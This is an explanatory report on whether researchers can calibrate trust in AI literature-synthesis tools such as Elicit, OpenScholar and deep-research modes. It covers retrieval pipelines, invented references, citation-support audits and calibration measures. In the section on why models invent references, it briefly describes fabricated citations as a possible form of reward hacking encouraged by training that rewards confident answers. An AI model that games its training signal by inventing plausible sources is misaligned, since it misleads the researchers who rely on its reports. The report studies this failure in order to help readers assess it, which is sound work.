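# Can researchers calibrate their trust in AI literature synthesis without seeing the sources?

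## What does it mean to calibrate trust in an AI literature synthesis?

A literature synthesis tool takes a research question, searches for papers, reads some of their text and writes an answer with citations, using a large language model (a program trained to produce text). Elicit, a company that sells one of these tools, suggests using its reports as answers to important questions, as a way to find new papers, and as very rough drafts of a related-work section. The text arrives in seconds or minutes and may draw on dozens of papers, far more than anyone could read in that time, so users often decide how much of it to believe before opening any of them. Calibrating trust means making that belief match how often the tool is right. How hard this is depends largely on how the tool produces its text.

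### How a question becomes a cited answer

Suppose a sleep researcher asks OpenScholar whether afternoon naps improve memory in older adults. OpenScholar, an open system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example because *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps it follows. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), OpenScholar laid the groundwork for the report writer in Asta, the institute's current research tool.

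Before any question came in, the developers cut the main text of 45 million open-access papers into 250-word blocks and used a model to turn each block into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When the nap question comes in, the system turns it into a vector too and fetches the 100 nearest blocks. It also runs keyword searches in Semantic Scholar, a large index of papers, and takes the ten most cited results for each keyword. Finally, it searches academic sites on the web and adds the full text of each open-access paper it finds to the pool, or just the abstract if the paper isn't open access.

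Next, another model, the reranker, scores each block's relevance to the question, with some credit for papers that have many citations. At most three blocks from any one paper go to the model that writes the answer, so that model may receive only about 750 words of a forty-page article on napping, unless a later search brings in more.

The language model now drafts an answer in which each citation marker points to a particular block. It writes up to three comments on its draft, searches again where it has noted a gap, and revises. Finally, it checks for sentences that need a source but have none, looks through the retrieved blocks for one that fits, and inserts the citation. A citation added this way shows that the model found a suitable block for the sentence, but not that the sentence came from that block.

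Commercial tools work similarly. Elicit searches more than 138 million papers, writes screening criteria for the question, applies them, decides what data to extract from the remaining papers, and then writes the report. In an undated notice, Elicit told users that an average report used the full text of 40% of its papers, up from 30%. The tool had abstracts for the other 60%.

More elaborate systems divide the work among several programs. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which one program splits the question into tasks, several readers extract evidence, an aggregator condenses the extracts into short reports, and a writer combines those into a long one. Each piece of evidence carries a document identifier that reaches the bibliography unchanged, but the wording of a finding changes as it passes through a reader, the aggregator and the writer.

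### Where the tools search, and for how long

Some tools search a fixed scholarly index and others browse the open web. In the guide *Lost in the AI Search Maze?*, Tay (2026), a librarian at Singapore Management University, lists Consensus, Undermind, Scopus AI and Google Scholar Labs as index tools. Gemini Deep Research, ChatGPT's deep research and Claude's Research mode search the web, where they can find government reports, policy papers and news that an academic index mostly lacks. Tay thinks these web tools may also be more likely to invent sources. Indexes have gaps too, and products that use the same index can share them. According to Times Higher Education's *Beyond search*, Elicit, Consensus and Undermind all draw on Semantic Scholar.

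The other difference is how much searching the tool does. A quick answer comes from a single pass and may draw on few papers. Primo Research Assistant, which many university libraries offer, uses only the top five results. A deep-research tool searches, reads, and searches again based on what it found. According to OpenAI's *Research with ChatGPT* (2026), ordinary search takes a few seconds and deep research takes 5 to 30 minutes. Undermind takes around ten minutes. The deep modes of Elicit and Consensus can go through 1,000 papers and analyse the top 50, according to HKUST Library's *A Snapshot of GenAI Tools for Research*. But a deep search can just as well end in a ranked list of papers as in prose, as Tay points out in *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*. Such a list contains no claims about what the papers found, so the user only has to trust the selection.

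These categories have begun to blur. Elicit's newer Research Agent searches both the company's academic corpus and the wider web, with a slider that runs from "Fastest" to "Smartest". Elicit reports that the middle and top settings usually produce the same headline conclusion on the same question, but the top setting tends to add contrary studies and limitations, such as several publications describing the same participants. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but if it is right, it should worry hurried readers, because the headline conclusion they read first usually won't show whether the answer has left out such details.

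### Four ways for a synthesis to go wrong

Back to the nap question. The papers in these examples are invented.

Suppose an AI literature synthesis includes the claim that naps raised word recall by 12%, citing Okafor and Lindqvist (2021). If no such paper exists, the reference is fabricated. The synthesis might instead cite Brandt (2018), a real paper that doesn't support the claim because Brandt measured reaction times and never tested recall. Or it might cite Ferreira (2020), who did find better recall, but in 24 retired night-shift workers who had slept badly the night before. If the synthesis then generalizes this to naps improving memory in older adults, the finding is real but its qualifications are missing. Finally, the synthesis might describe every paper it cites correctly but omit two large trials that found no benefit, because they used the phrase "daytime sleep" and the search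 missed them.

*A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* adds that a model may write a summary that reflects its training data rather than the papers it has just retrieved. This is easy to overlook because a claim in the summary can be correct and cite a relevant paper, even if that paper doesn't contain the claim.

Developers have made the most progress against fabricated references, because software can detect them without understanding the text. In *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, Tay describes a method in which the language model writes only a code for each passage, and ordinary software replaces the code with the full reference and flags any code that matches nothing in the database. This confirms that the paper exists, but doesn't check whether the sentence citing it describes it correctly.

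The failures also differ in whether checking citations can reveal them. A fabricated reference, an unsupported claim and a lost qualification each appear in a claim-citation pair, one statement together with one source cited for it, which somebody could look up. A missing paper leaves no pair to check, so the conclusion could be wrong even if every sentence in the synthesis passed every check.

### Support is not truth

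A source supports a claim if a careful reader would agree that the source states or implies it, whether or not the claim is true. Tay gives the example of a synthesis that says the Earth is flat and cites a document by Tay. If the document contains that statement, the citation is faithful even though the claim is false. Conversely, the claim about naps and word recall might be true even though Brandt never tested it.

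A little arithmetic shows how the two combine. Let *s* be the share of claims that their sources support, *t* the share of supported claims that are true, and *u* the share of unsupported claims that happen to be true anyway. Then the share of true claims in the synthesis is

*s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × *u*.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI tool reports its sources accurately in 80% of its claims, and that 70% of those claims are true, compared with 40% of the misreported ones. Then 64% of all its claims are true (0.56 + 0.08). Eliminating misreporting would raise that only to 70%, because the remaining errors would come from the literature itself. A researcher who says "I trust this tool" may mean that it reports sources accurately or that its claims are true. Evaluations of citations help measure how accurately the tool reports its sources. Estimating how often accurately reported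 claims are true takes knowledge of the field, and a well-made synthesis of weak studies can make that harder because it reads so smoothly.

### Trust, reliance, calibration and discrimination

The vocabulary of trust calibration comes from research on autopilots and industrial controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which for a synthesis means using a claim without checking it. Workload and time pressure also affect reliance, so a researcher facing a grant deadline may rely on a paragraph she doesn't much trust. Experiments often fail to separate trust from reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers have used the same measure, how often people go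 along with an AI's predictions, for both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in an automated system and what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust. For a literature synthesis, this match can be expressed numerically. A reader is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims she gives 80% confidence turn out to be right. Discrimination is the ability to tell right claims from wrong ones within a single report.

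Suppose a synthesis makes 100 claims, 80 of which are supported by the cited sources, and three readers judge how likely each claim is to be supported. Ana gives every claim 80%. Ben can roughly tell which claims are weaker. He gives 96% to fifty claims, of which 48 are supported, and 64% to the other fifty, of which 32 are supported. Clara is excellent at spotting errors but trusts the tool far too much. She gives 99% to the 80 supported claims and 90% to the 20 unsupported ones.

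The Brier score is a standard way to grade a reader's confidence in claims. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one, so lower is better. The score equals calibration error, minus resolution (how far the reader's confidence separates supported claims from unsupported ones), plus a constant that depends only on the overall share of supported claims. Here that share is 80%, so the constant is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses this breakdown to grade people who had to tell blast cells, a kind of immature cell, from other cells.

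| Reader | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Unsupported claims among the 50 she or he trusts least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 10 on average (ties broken at random) |
| Ben | 0 | 0.026 | 0.134 | 18 |
| Clara | 0.162 | 0.160 | 0.162 | 20 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated but cannot say which 20 claims are wrong. If she has time to check 50, she can do no better than choose them at random. Clara has the worst score of the three, but she is the one who would find every error if she doubted the tool enough to look.

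Ana could have got her 80% from a published evaluation of the same tool on the same kind of question, without opening a single source. Ben and Clara needed something that varied from claim to claim. Calibration is therefore easier to achieve than discrimination. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out that a language model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but can't discriminate between right and wrong answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found something close to this in some of the datasets it examined, where an AI's confidence looked much the same whether its prediction was right or wrong.

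Readers with weak discrimination have to discard many correct claims to get rid of the wrong ones. One way to measure discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Ben scores 0.75. Yona and colleagues found that the confidence signals of language models mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a score of 0.71 that was wrong a quarter of the time. To bring its errors down to 5% by dropping the answers it was least sure of, they had to drop 52% of the correct ones. Their questions were short and factual, and the models had no search tools, so the 52% figure doesn't carry over to literature synthesis. But a reader with Ben's score who wants a nearly error-free set of claims will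 still discard many correct ones.

People judging from the text alone seem to be worse placed than Ana. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a model's explanation of its answer, but not its internal confidence, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Participants tended to overestimate accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. The models are now old, and most participants were not experts in the subjects. A specialist reading about her own field may well do better.

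Lee and See also define specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function rather than to the system as a whole. A researcher can reasonably be sure that a tool's references exist, less sure that it describes them correctly, and quite unsure that it found everything. The question "How much do you trust Elicit?" combines these three judgments into one.

### Three ways of not seeing the sources

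A researcher may be able to open the sources but not have time to do so. She can still check a sample, start with the most important claims, or use software for some of the comparison. Some tools also display excerpts from the source. Consensus shows the underlying text when the user hovers over a citation, and Elicit lets the user click through to supporting quotes. A quotation is good evidence that the words are in the paper, but it won't reveal a limitation disclosed six pages later.

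A paywall is a different obstacle, because a researcher without access can't read the paper, however diligent they are. The tool and its user may also have different access. Tay reports that Consensus has agreements with publishers including Wiley, Sage and Taylor & Francis, which let it use full texts that an independent scholar might be unable to open. Undermind has no such agreements and uses only titles and abstracts for paywalled papers, so a professor with a good library may be able to read far more than the tool did. Researchers can get past a paywall with a library login, a copy from the author, or help from a colleague at a richer university. Elicit offers a browser extension that fetches papers through the user's own institutional login, and users can also upload PDFs by hand. An automated checker can't get past a paywall unless it has its own access.

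Readers may also not be told what the tool read. Even with every cited paper open, a reader might not know whether the tool used the methods section or only the abstract, or which searches it ran. The remedy is mostly up to the vendor. Elicit labels papers "Full text", "PDF link available" or "Abstract only", and its reports let users export the list of papers it screened, with the reasoning for each decision. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a list of sources used and a history of the tool's activity. Records like these are also the only remedy that directly helps with missing papers. Opening every citation cannot reveal a trial that the tool never retrieved, but a list of searches might show that the tool never searched for "daytime sleep".

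## Do the cited papers exist?

Language models still invent many of the references they write from memory, but tools that copy references from a database almost never do. Users of those tools don't need to open the cited papers to be fairly confident that they exist.

### Why models invent references

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. That text includes many reference lists, from which the model learns what a reference to a nap study looks like. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this training favours plausible text over accurate text. Later training on human feedback can make this worse, because it tends to penalise "I don't know" and reward a confident answer. If someone asks for a source, the model may combine real researchers' names, a likely title and a well-known journal into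 a paper that nobody wrote, as Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe in *GHOSTCITE*.

The later training also makes models much more likely to cite sources. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found citations in 5.3% of responses from the basic version of OLMo-2, compared with 76% from the version trained to follow instructions. Across all the models tested, 42.9% of citations were fabricated, and the study could not determine whether another 35.4% were real.

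Models do better with famous papers, which appear many times in their training data. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. About 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Naser (2026) tested ten models in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, and all of them did worse when asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones. Unfortunately, recent papers are often the ones a researcher hasn't heard of.

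### How often models get references wrong from memory

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and, in April and July 2026, asked the models to supply it without web search. In 55.4% of the 24,518 answers, the title matched nothing in four large indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference was itself a published fabrication, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name.

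Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and when it did answer, the rate was 21.3%. Models also made mistakes about papers that do exist. Among answers that named a real paper with a working identifier, 97% had the right journal but only 52% had the right authors. When the author list was wrong, usually the first author was correct and the coauthors were made up.

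Xu and colleagues found error rates from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Turning on online search made no consistent difference, and GPT-5's error rate was higher with search (59%) than without it (43%). But they turned search on through a third-party service, which may not have activated the vendors' own search systems, and they turned on step-by-step reasoning at the same time. The result is therefore weak evidence about products built around search. It is still a reason not to assume that a model with search turned on takes its references from the search results.

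Naser tested ten models without retrieval. Between 11.4% and 56.8% of their citations, depending on the model, had no close match in three databases. With a slightly looser matching rule, the range fell to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Most of the difference came from near-matches, and when Naser had another model search the web for 75 of these, it confirmed 71 as real papers. Only 6% of the citations that failed the strict rule resembled no indexed work, so most of the "hallucinated" references were probably garbled versions of real ones.

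Definitions of a hallucinated reference vary too. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if the work doesn't exist or the author list is substantially wrong. A real title with invented coauthors could therefore count as a hallucination, whereas Topaz and colleagues would call it verifiable. It helps to check the definitions before comparing two published error rates.

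### How a tool can almost rule out invented references

The most reliable solution is to never let the model write a reference. In the identifier method that Tay describes, the model writes only a label for each passage, and ordinary code fills in the rest of the reference from a database record. Suppose a tool has retrieved three passages for the nap question and labelled them R1, R2 and R3. If the model cites [R7], the code finds no such passage and makes the model try again.

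Language models are unpredictable, but neither the check nor the filling-in uses one. The check also stops the model from citing a real paper that it remembers but the tool never retrieved. Copying the details from a record prevents the garbled references that are so common when models write from memory. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant with tagged references of this kind, gives as its motive an evaluation in which models got the DOI wrong more often than any other field. (A DOI is the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper.)

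Tay thinks that Undermind, Consensus and Scite use something similar, although the vendors don't always publish the details. To see whether it works, Tay ran 50 references from Consensus and 50 from Undermind through an automatic checker. The checker matched 93 of them, 14 with small errors such as a wrong year. Tay looked up the other seven by hand, and all were real papers. Tay calls the test small and informal, and even with no invented references in 100, the true rate could be up to about 3%. But the result agrees with two studies from 2024, in which Elicit and SciSpace invented essentially no references.

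Other recent evidence also suggests that dedicated academic tools rarely invent references. *BizSage* (2026) introduces a research agent for business studies and reports no invented references among the 894 citations checked, compared with five and two for two competing agents. A writer at McGill University tested Consensus by asking about "venous vitreous adenoma", a disease the writer had made up, and Consensus found no relevant papers. None of this evidence comes from a large independent audit of current commercial tools, but a researcher could reasonably be at least 97% confident that a reference from a dedicated academic tool exists.

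### Why web-browsing tools are less protected

A tool with its own index has a complete list of the documents it can cite, so code can check every reference against that list. The web has no such list, and pages move or disappear. Tay gives this as one reason general deep-research tools have been more prone to invented references and broken links than academic ones. A web tool could still limit its citations to pages it has opened, but users usually can't tell whether it does.

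In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten systems that could search the web. They classed a web address as invented if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, the systems invented 3% to 13% of the addresses they cited. The two deep-research agents invented 10.7% on average, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems, but Google's agent invented 13.3% and OpenAI's only 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they couldn't inspect how it works.

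These were 2025 systems, so current ones may do better. A paper cited with an invented address may still exist, since a model can attach a bad link to a real article. The archive may also have missed some pages that did exist.

The problem is also quite easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program for checking links and let them correct their own answers. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because the website blocked automated visitors or had a paywall.

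### Invented references in published papers

Much of the alarm about invented references concerns published papers, and figures from those papers don't measure how often a synthesis tool invents a reference. Many authors don't use AI to find references, and others catch the invented ones before they submit. The published record also doesn't show which tool produced an invented reference, or whether that tool could search for sources.

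Three large audits have checked whether cited papers exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for cited titles they couldn't match in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search because of typos or obscure sources, so the team measured the failure rate before ChatGPT and treated only the later excess as invented. Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, instead judged references one by one, using software and a language model. Three reviewers checked a sample of the results and found 91% correct, but the design couldn't show how many invented references the system had missed. In the third audit, Xu and colleagues had sixteen assistants check every reference that their software flagged.

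| Audit | Papers | References checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million preprints and journal articles | 111 million | About 146,932 invented references in 2025, if the trend up to August continued |
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | 97.1 million | 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 AI and computer security papers, 2020 to 2025 | 2.2 million | 603 untraceable references in 486 papers |

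All three show a rise. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports the *Lancet* letter's finding that one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Estimates of how common invented references are differ widely. Zhao and colleagues and the *Lancet* letter both covered PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references there were invented in August 2025. At about 51 references per paper, that is roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. The letter reports 51 per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025. Much of the gap probably arises because the letter covered only references with a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so many invented references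 would have been excluded before checking began. The higher estimate may also include some real papers with badly garbled titles.

It is also unclear which tools are responsible. Tay blames chatbots that answer from memory. Zhao and colleagues note that the steepest rise began only in mid-2024, and suggest that AI search and research assistants may have contributed by adding citations automatically. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the *Lancet* letter also mentions paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts.

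### Looking up a reference without opening the paper

Anyone can check whether a paper exists, even if it is behind a paywall, because its bibliographic record is normally public. If the reference has a DOI or a PubMed number, the researcher can look it up and check that the title and authors match those in the synthesis. If it has no identifier, she can search for the title in several indexes and compare the authors, year and journal. Free programs run these checks on a whole reference list at once.

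Comparing the details is important because an identifier can be real but belong to another work. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, one model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. A checker that tested only whether the number worked would have accepted the citation. Nature (2026) describes a citation whose title resembled that of a 2021 preprint by a researcher named Cabanac. The citation listed the journal as *Nature*, where the preprint never appeared, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint.

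A failed lookup doesn't prove that a reference is invented. The paper's title may have changed between preprint and publication, or the index may not cover that kind of source. US court decisions, for example, are missing from the main academic indexes. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) therefore recommends that a person review each failure before rejecting the reference.

A failed lookup is strong evidence that a paper doesn't exist if the reference came from a chatbot without search, but fairly weak evidence if it came from Undermind. Xu and colleagues used the same software to check references that models had written from memory and references in published papers. About half of the references written from memory failed, and 392 of the 400 failures they checked by hand were invalid. Only 2,530 of the 2.2 million references in published papers failed, and 1,301 of those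 were real papers. All seven suspicious references in Tay's test were also real.

Lookups can also accept invented references. Once a published paper cites an invented work, Google Scholar may list that work as its own entry. Xu and colleagues found that several papers had cited a supposed 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips, but its volume and page numbers didn't fit the journal and no copy seemed to exist. Zhao and colleagues report that such entries are growing in number. Their audit accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it, so it would have missed an invented work cited that often. The identifier method has the same weakness, since code that copies records from an index will also copy false ones. If a paper appears only in other papers' reference lists, checking the journal's table of contents can show whether it exists.

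Asking a chatbot whether a paper exists is an unreliable check. Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and the models judged only 38% correctly on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. The models had online search turned on, but again through the third-party service.

A reference that passes a careful lookup almost certainly belongs to a real paper, but the paper may have nothing to do with the question. In the *BizSage* comparison, about 40% of one agent's valid citations came from unrelated fields. The paper may also cite invented sources. According to CIDRAP's report on the *Lancet* letter, the rate of invented references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Reviews are an obvious source for a synthesis tool. In the nap example, Brandt (2018) would pass every check described here, even though Brandt never tested anyone's recall.

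## Do the cited papers support the claims attached to them?

Often they don't. Citations from deep-research tools usually link to real pages on the right subject, but in recent evaluations, between a fifth and three fifths of the citations didn't support their claims, depending on the tool. Evaluators count support in different ways, so readers need to know the method to interpret a score.

### How evaluators measure support

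An evaluator first splits the synthesis into claims, usually one per sentence. She sets aside sentences that need no source, such as transitions and summaries of earlier points, and pairs each remaining claim with its citations. Then she fetches the cited pages and judges whether each one supports its claim. A person can do this by hand, but a long report may contain 200 claim-citation pairs, so in most recent studies a language model makes the judgements and people check a small sample of them.

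The results usually go into two scores. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources fully support, so every claim that needs a citation but has none lowers a tool's recall. A researcher looking at one citation mostly cares about precision.

Suppose a tool answers the nap question with five claims and cites four imaginary papers.

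| Claim | Papers cited | What those papers contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A 30-minute nap improves word recall in adults over 65. | Adler, Bianchi | Both found this. |
| 2. The benefit lasts until the next morning. | Bianchi, Costa | Bianchi found this. Costa didn't test memory. |
| 3. Naps of more than an hour cause grogginess and worse sleep that night. | Costa | Costa found grogginess but didn't measure sleep that night. |
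| 4. About a quarter of adults over 65 nap every day. | None | |
| 5. Naps also improve recall in people with mild memory problems. | Brandt | Brandt measured only reaction times. |

Three of the report's six citations support their claims (both citations for claim 1, and Bianchi for claim 2), so precision is 3/6, or 50%. The cited papers fully support two of the five claims (1 and 2), so recall is 2/5, or 40%. Many studies combine precision and recall in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.44 here.

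The stray citation to Costa for claim 2 lowers only precision, because Bianchi's paper is enough to support the claim, whereas the missing citation for claim 4 lowers only recall.

Suppose that Bianchi's introduction gives the figure in claim 4, and that Adler also tested people with memory problems and found the benefit in claim 5. The report's reference list then supports four of the five claims, although its citations support only two. A claim can therefore fail a citation check even when another paper in the same list provides good evidence for it.

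### How OpenScholar compares with experts

Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar on ScholarQABench, their benchmark of 2,967 expert-written questions in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. On questions that need several papers, OpenScholar's F1 score ranged from 37.5 to 63.1 out of 100, depending on the field and on which language model wrote the answer. PaperQA2, another system for scientific literature, scored between 47.2 and 56.7. GPT-4o scored below 1 when it answered without searching the literature, because most of the papers it cited didn't exist and the abstracts of the real ones rarely supported its claims. These figures come from the 2024 preprint and are for that year's models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

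The University of Washington says the published benchmark has about 3,000 questions. Ai2 reports that the benchmark's computer science part has since become ScholarQA-CS2, which belongs to a larger suite called AstaBench.

Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release on the version that *Nature* published in February, describes OpenScholar's citation accuracy as similar to that of human experts. But if the published scores are close to those in the preprint, OpenScholar can match the experts only if they also score far below 100. Experts may cite loosely, or the measure may be too strict. Asai and colleagues suspect the latter, because they scored each sentence separately and found that uncited sentences often had support from a citation in a neighbouring sentence, as they routinely do in reviews written by hand.

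In a better-known part of the same project, sixteen scientists compared OpenScholar's answers with expert-written ones on 108 questions. They preferred OpenScholar's 51% of the time when a small Llama model wrote them and 70% of the time when GPT-4o did. But they were rating organisation, coverage, relevance and usefulness, and Asai and colleagues warn that the scientists may not have looked closely at the citations. Only 9% of a sample of 59 written explanations mentioned citations as a reason for the preference. The result is therefore weak evidence that the cited papers supported the answers, although it is good evidence that scientists found the answers useful.

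### Tools that search the web

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited nine public tools as they stood in August 2025. They put 303 questions to each tool through its website, split the answers into statements and extracted the full text of the listed sources. A language model then made about 80,000 judgements of whether a source supported a statement. The model checked each statement against all the sources the tool had listed, including those not cited for that statement, so the audit could detect when a tool had listed a supporting source but cited a different one.

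Their "citation accuracy" is the same as precision, and it ranged from about 40% to 80% in the deep-research modes. OpenAI's deep research, running GPT-5, scored highest at 79.1%, followed by You.com (72.3%), Microsoft's Copilot (62.1%) and Perplexity (58.0%). Google's Gemini scored lowest, though the paper reports its score as 50.3% in the results table and 40.3% in the text. GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored only 31.4%.

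The audit also found that 12.5% of the relevant statements from OpenAI's deep research had no support in any listed source, compared with 53.6% for Gemini's and 97.5% for Perplexity's. Perplexity's figure is hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy of 58%. Its average answer had 30 statements and about six citations, so three or four citations per answer should have been accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support. Both figures can be true only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge had marked as irrelevant to the question.

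The individual scores should be treated as rough for other reasons too. More than half of the questions were leading questions on public controversies, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, which few scientists would ask a literature tool. About 15% of the web addresses gave an error, often because of a paywall, and the audit excluded those sources. When two people judged 100 of the pairs, their verdicts correlated only moderately with the model's (0.62).

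In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models instead of finished products, giving each the same kind of search agent and the same research questions. A program extracted the claim-citation pairs from each report. Each pair was then marked pass or fail separately on whether the link worked, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether the page supported the claim's specific facts.

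| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The links cited by all 11 commercial models worked more than 94% of the time and the pages were on the right topic more than 80% of the time, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The three open models did worse. Their cited pages supported 24% to 51% of the claims, and most of their attempts produced no properly cited report.

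A reader who checked GPT-5.4's citations only by clicking the link and glancing at the title would have rejected about 6% of them, but 52% failed on factual accuracy.

Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the newest models in any of the evaluations described here, and their scores show no trend that would help predict how later models perform.

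Several choices in the method probably made the models look worse than they were. The topic judge received text cut to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether the fact judge received the same cut text. Their pseudocode passes the same stored page to both judges, but the cut could have happened inside either test. If the fact judge received shortened pages, it would have failed any claim whose evidence came after the cut, as the results of a scientific paper usually do.

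That judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so some sentences may have failed because they were checked against a citation that was not meant to support them.

The study also seems smaller than reported. Onweller and colleagues report using 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 questions and fit 30. They don't name the model that acted as judge. They reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand while calibrating it, but don't report how often they agreed with it.

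Even so, cited papers probably do match a claim's topic more often than they support the claim. This gap appears in every commercial model tested. DeepTRACE, which tested different products and used a different judge that read whole pages, also found many unsupported citations.

### Does more searching help?

Onweller and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 cited less accurately when they were allowed more tool calls, such as searches. With a limit of two calls, the cited pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80.0% of Claude's. GPT-5.4's share fell to 45.9% with a limit of ten and 16.7% with a limit of 150. Claude's fell more slowly, to 74.4% and then 57.9%. The average drop from the lowest limit to the highest was 42 percentage points, even though the links still worked and the pages stayed on topic.

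Claude's 22-point decline is less certain than GPT-5.4's 62-point decline. At ten calls, 74.4% of Claude's citations had support and 92.3% had working links. The smallest sample that could produce both percentages is 39 citations. If the other samples were about that size, chance could explain a good part of Claude's decline, but GPT-5.4's is too large for chance to explain much of it.

Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models are overloaded with information. A model that has collected facts from dozens of pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. Asai and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the number of passages given to the model that writes the answer. With up to 25 passages, the F1 score of an ordinary small Llama model fell as low as 10. A larger Llama model, and a small one trained for the task, stayed at around 40.

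How much of each source a model reads also affects how well it supports its claims. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, had a small model that runs on a laptop answer 63 research questions, and varied how many characters of each source it could see. Raising the limit from 400 to 1,500 characters increased the share of supported claims from 45% to 58%, with more than half of the gain coming from the first increase, to 800 characters. At 1,500 characters, the model supported its claims equally well whether Chaganti gave it the ideal papers for the question or whatever the search found.

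Together, these results suggest that a tool may cite more accurately if it reads more of each paper instead of adding more papers. The larger models in commercial tools might not gain as much from the extra text. These tools also benefit from searching widely, since a short search can miss important studies.

DeepTRACE suggests the opposite about search length. GPT-5 in deep-research mode had a citation accuracy of 79.1%, more than double its score with ordinary search. But the two modes are separate products that probably differ in much more than the number of searches, including how they read pages and place citations. Onweller and colleagues changed only the search limit, so their test is better evidence about the effect of searching longer, although DeepTRACE better reflects what users of those products received. A user choosing between a quick mode and a deep one can't tell from search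 time alone which will cite more accurately.

### One report, many scores

It would be misleading to rank all these results together, with OpenAI's deep research (79%) just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 (77%) and both far ahead of OpenScholar (about 50), because a report's score depends on the scoring rule. For example, the five-claim nap report has 50% precision and 40% recall, but it would score quite differently under other published rules.

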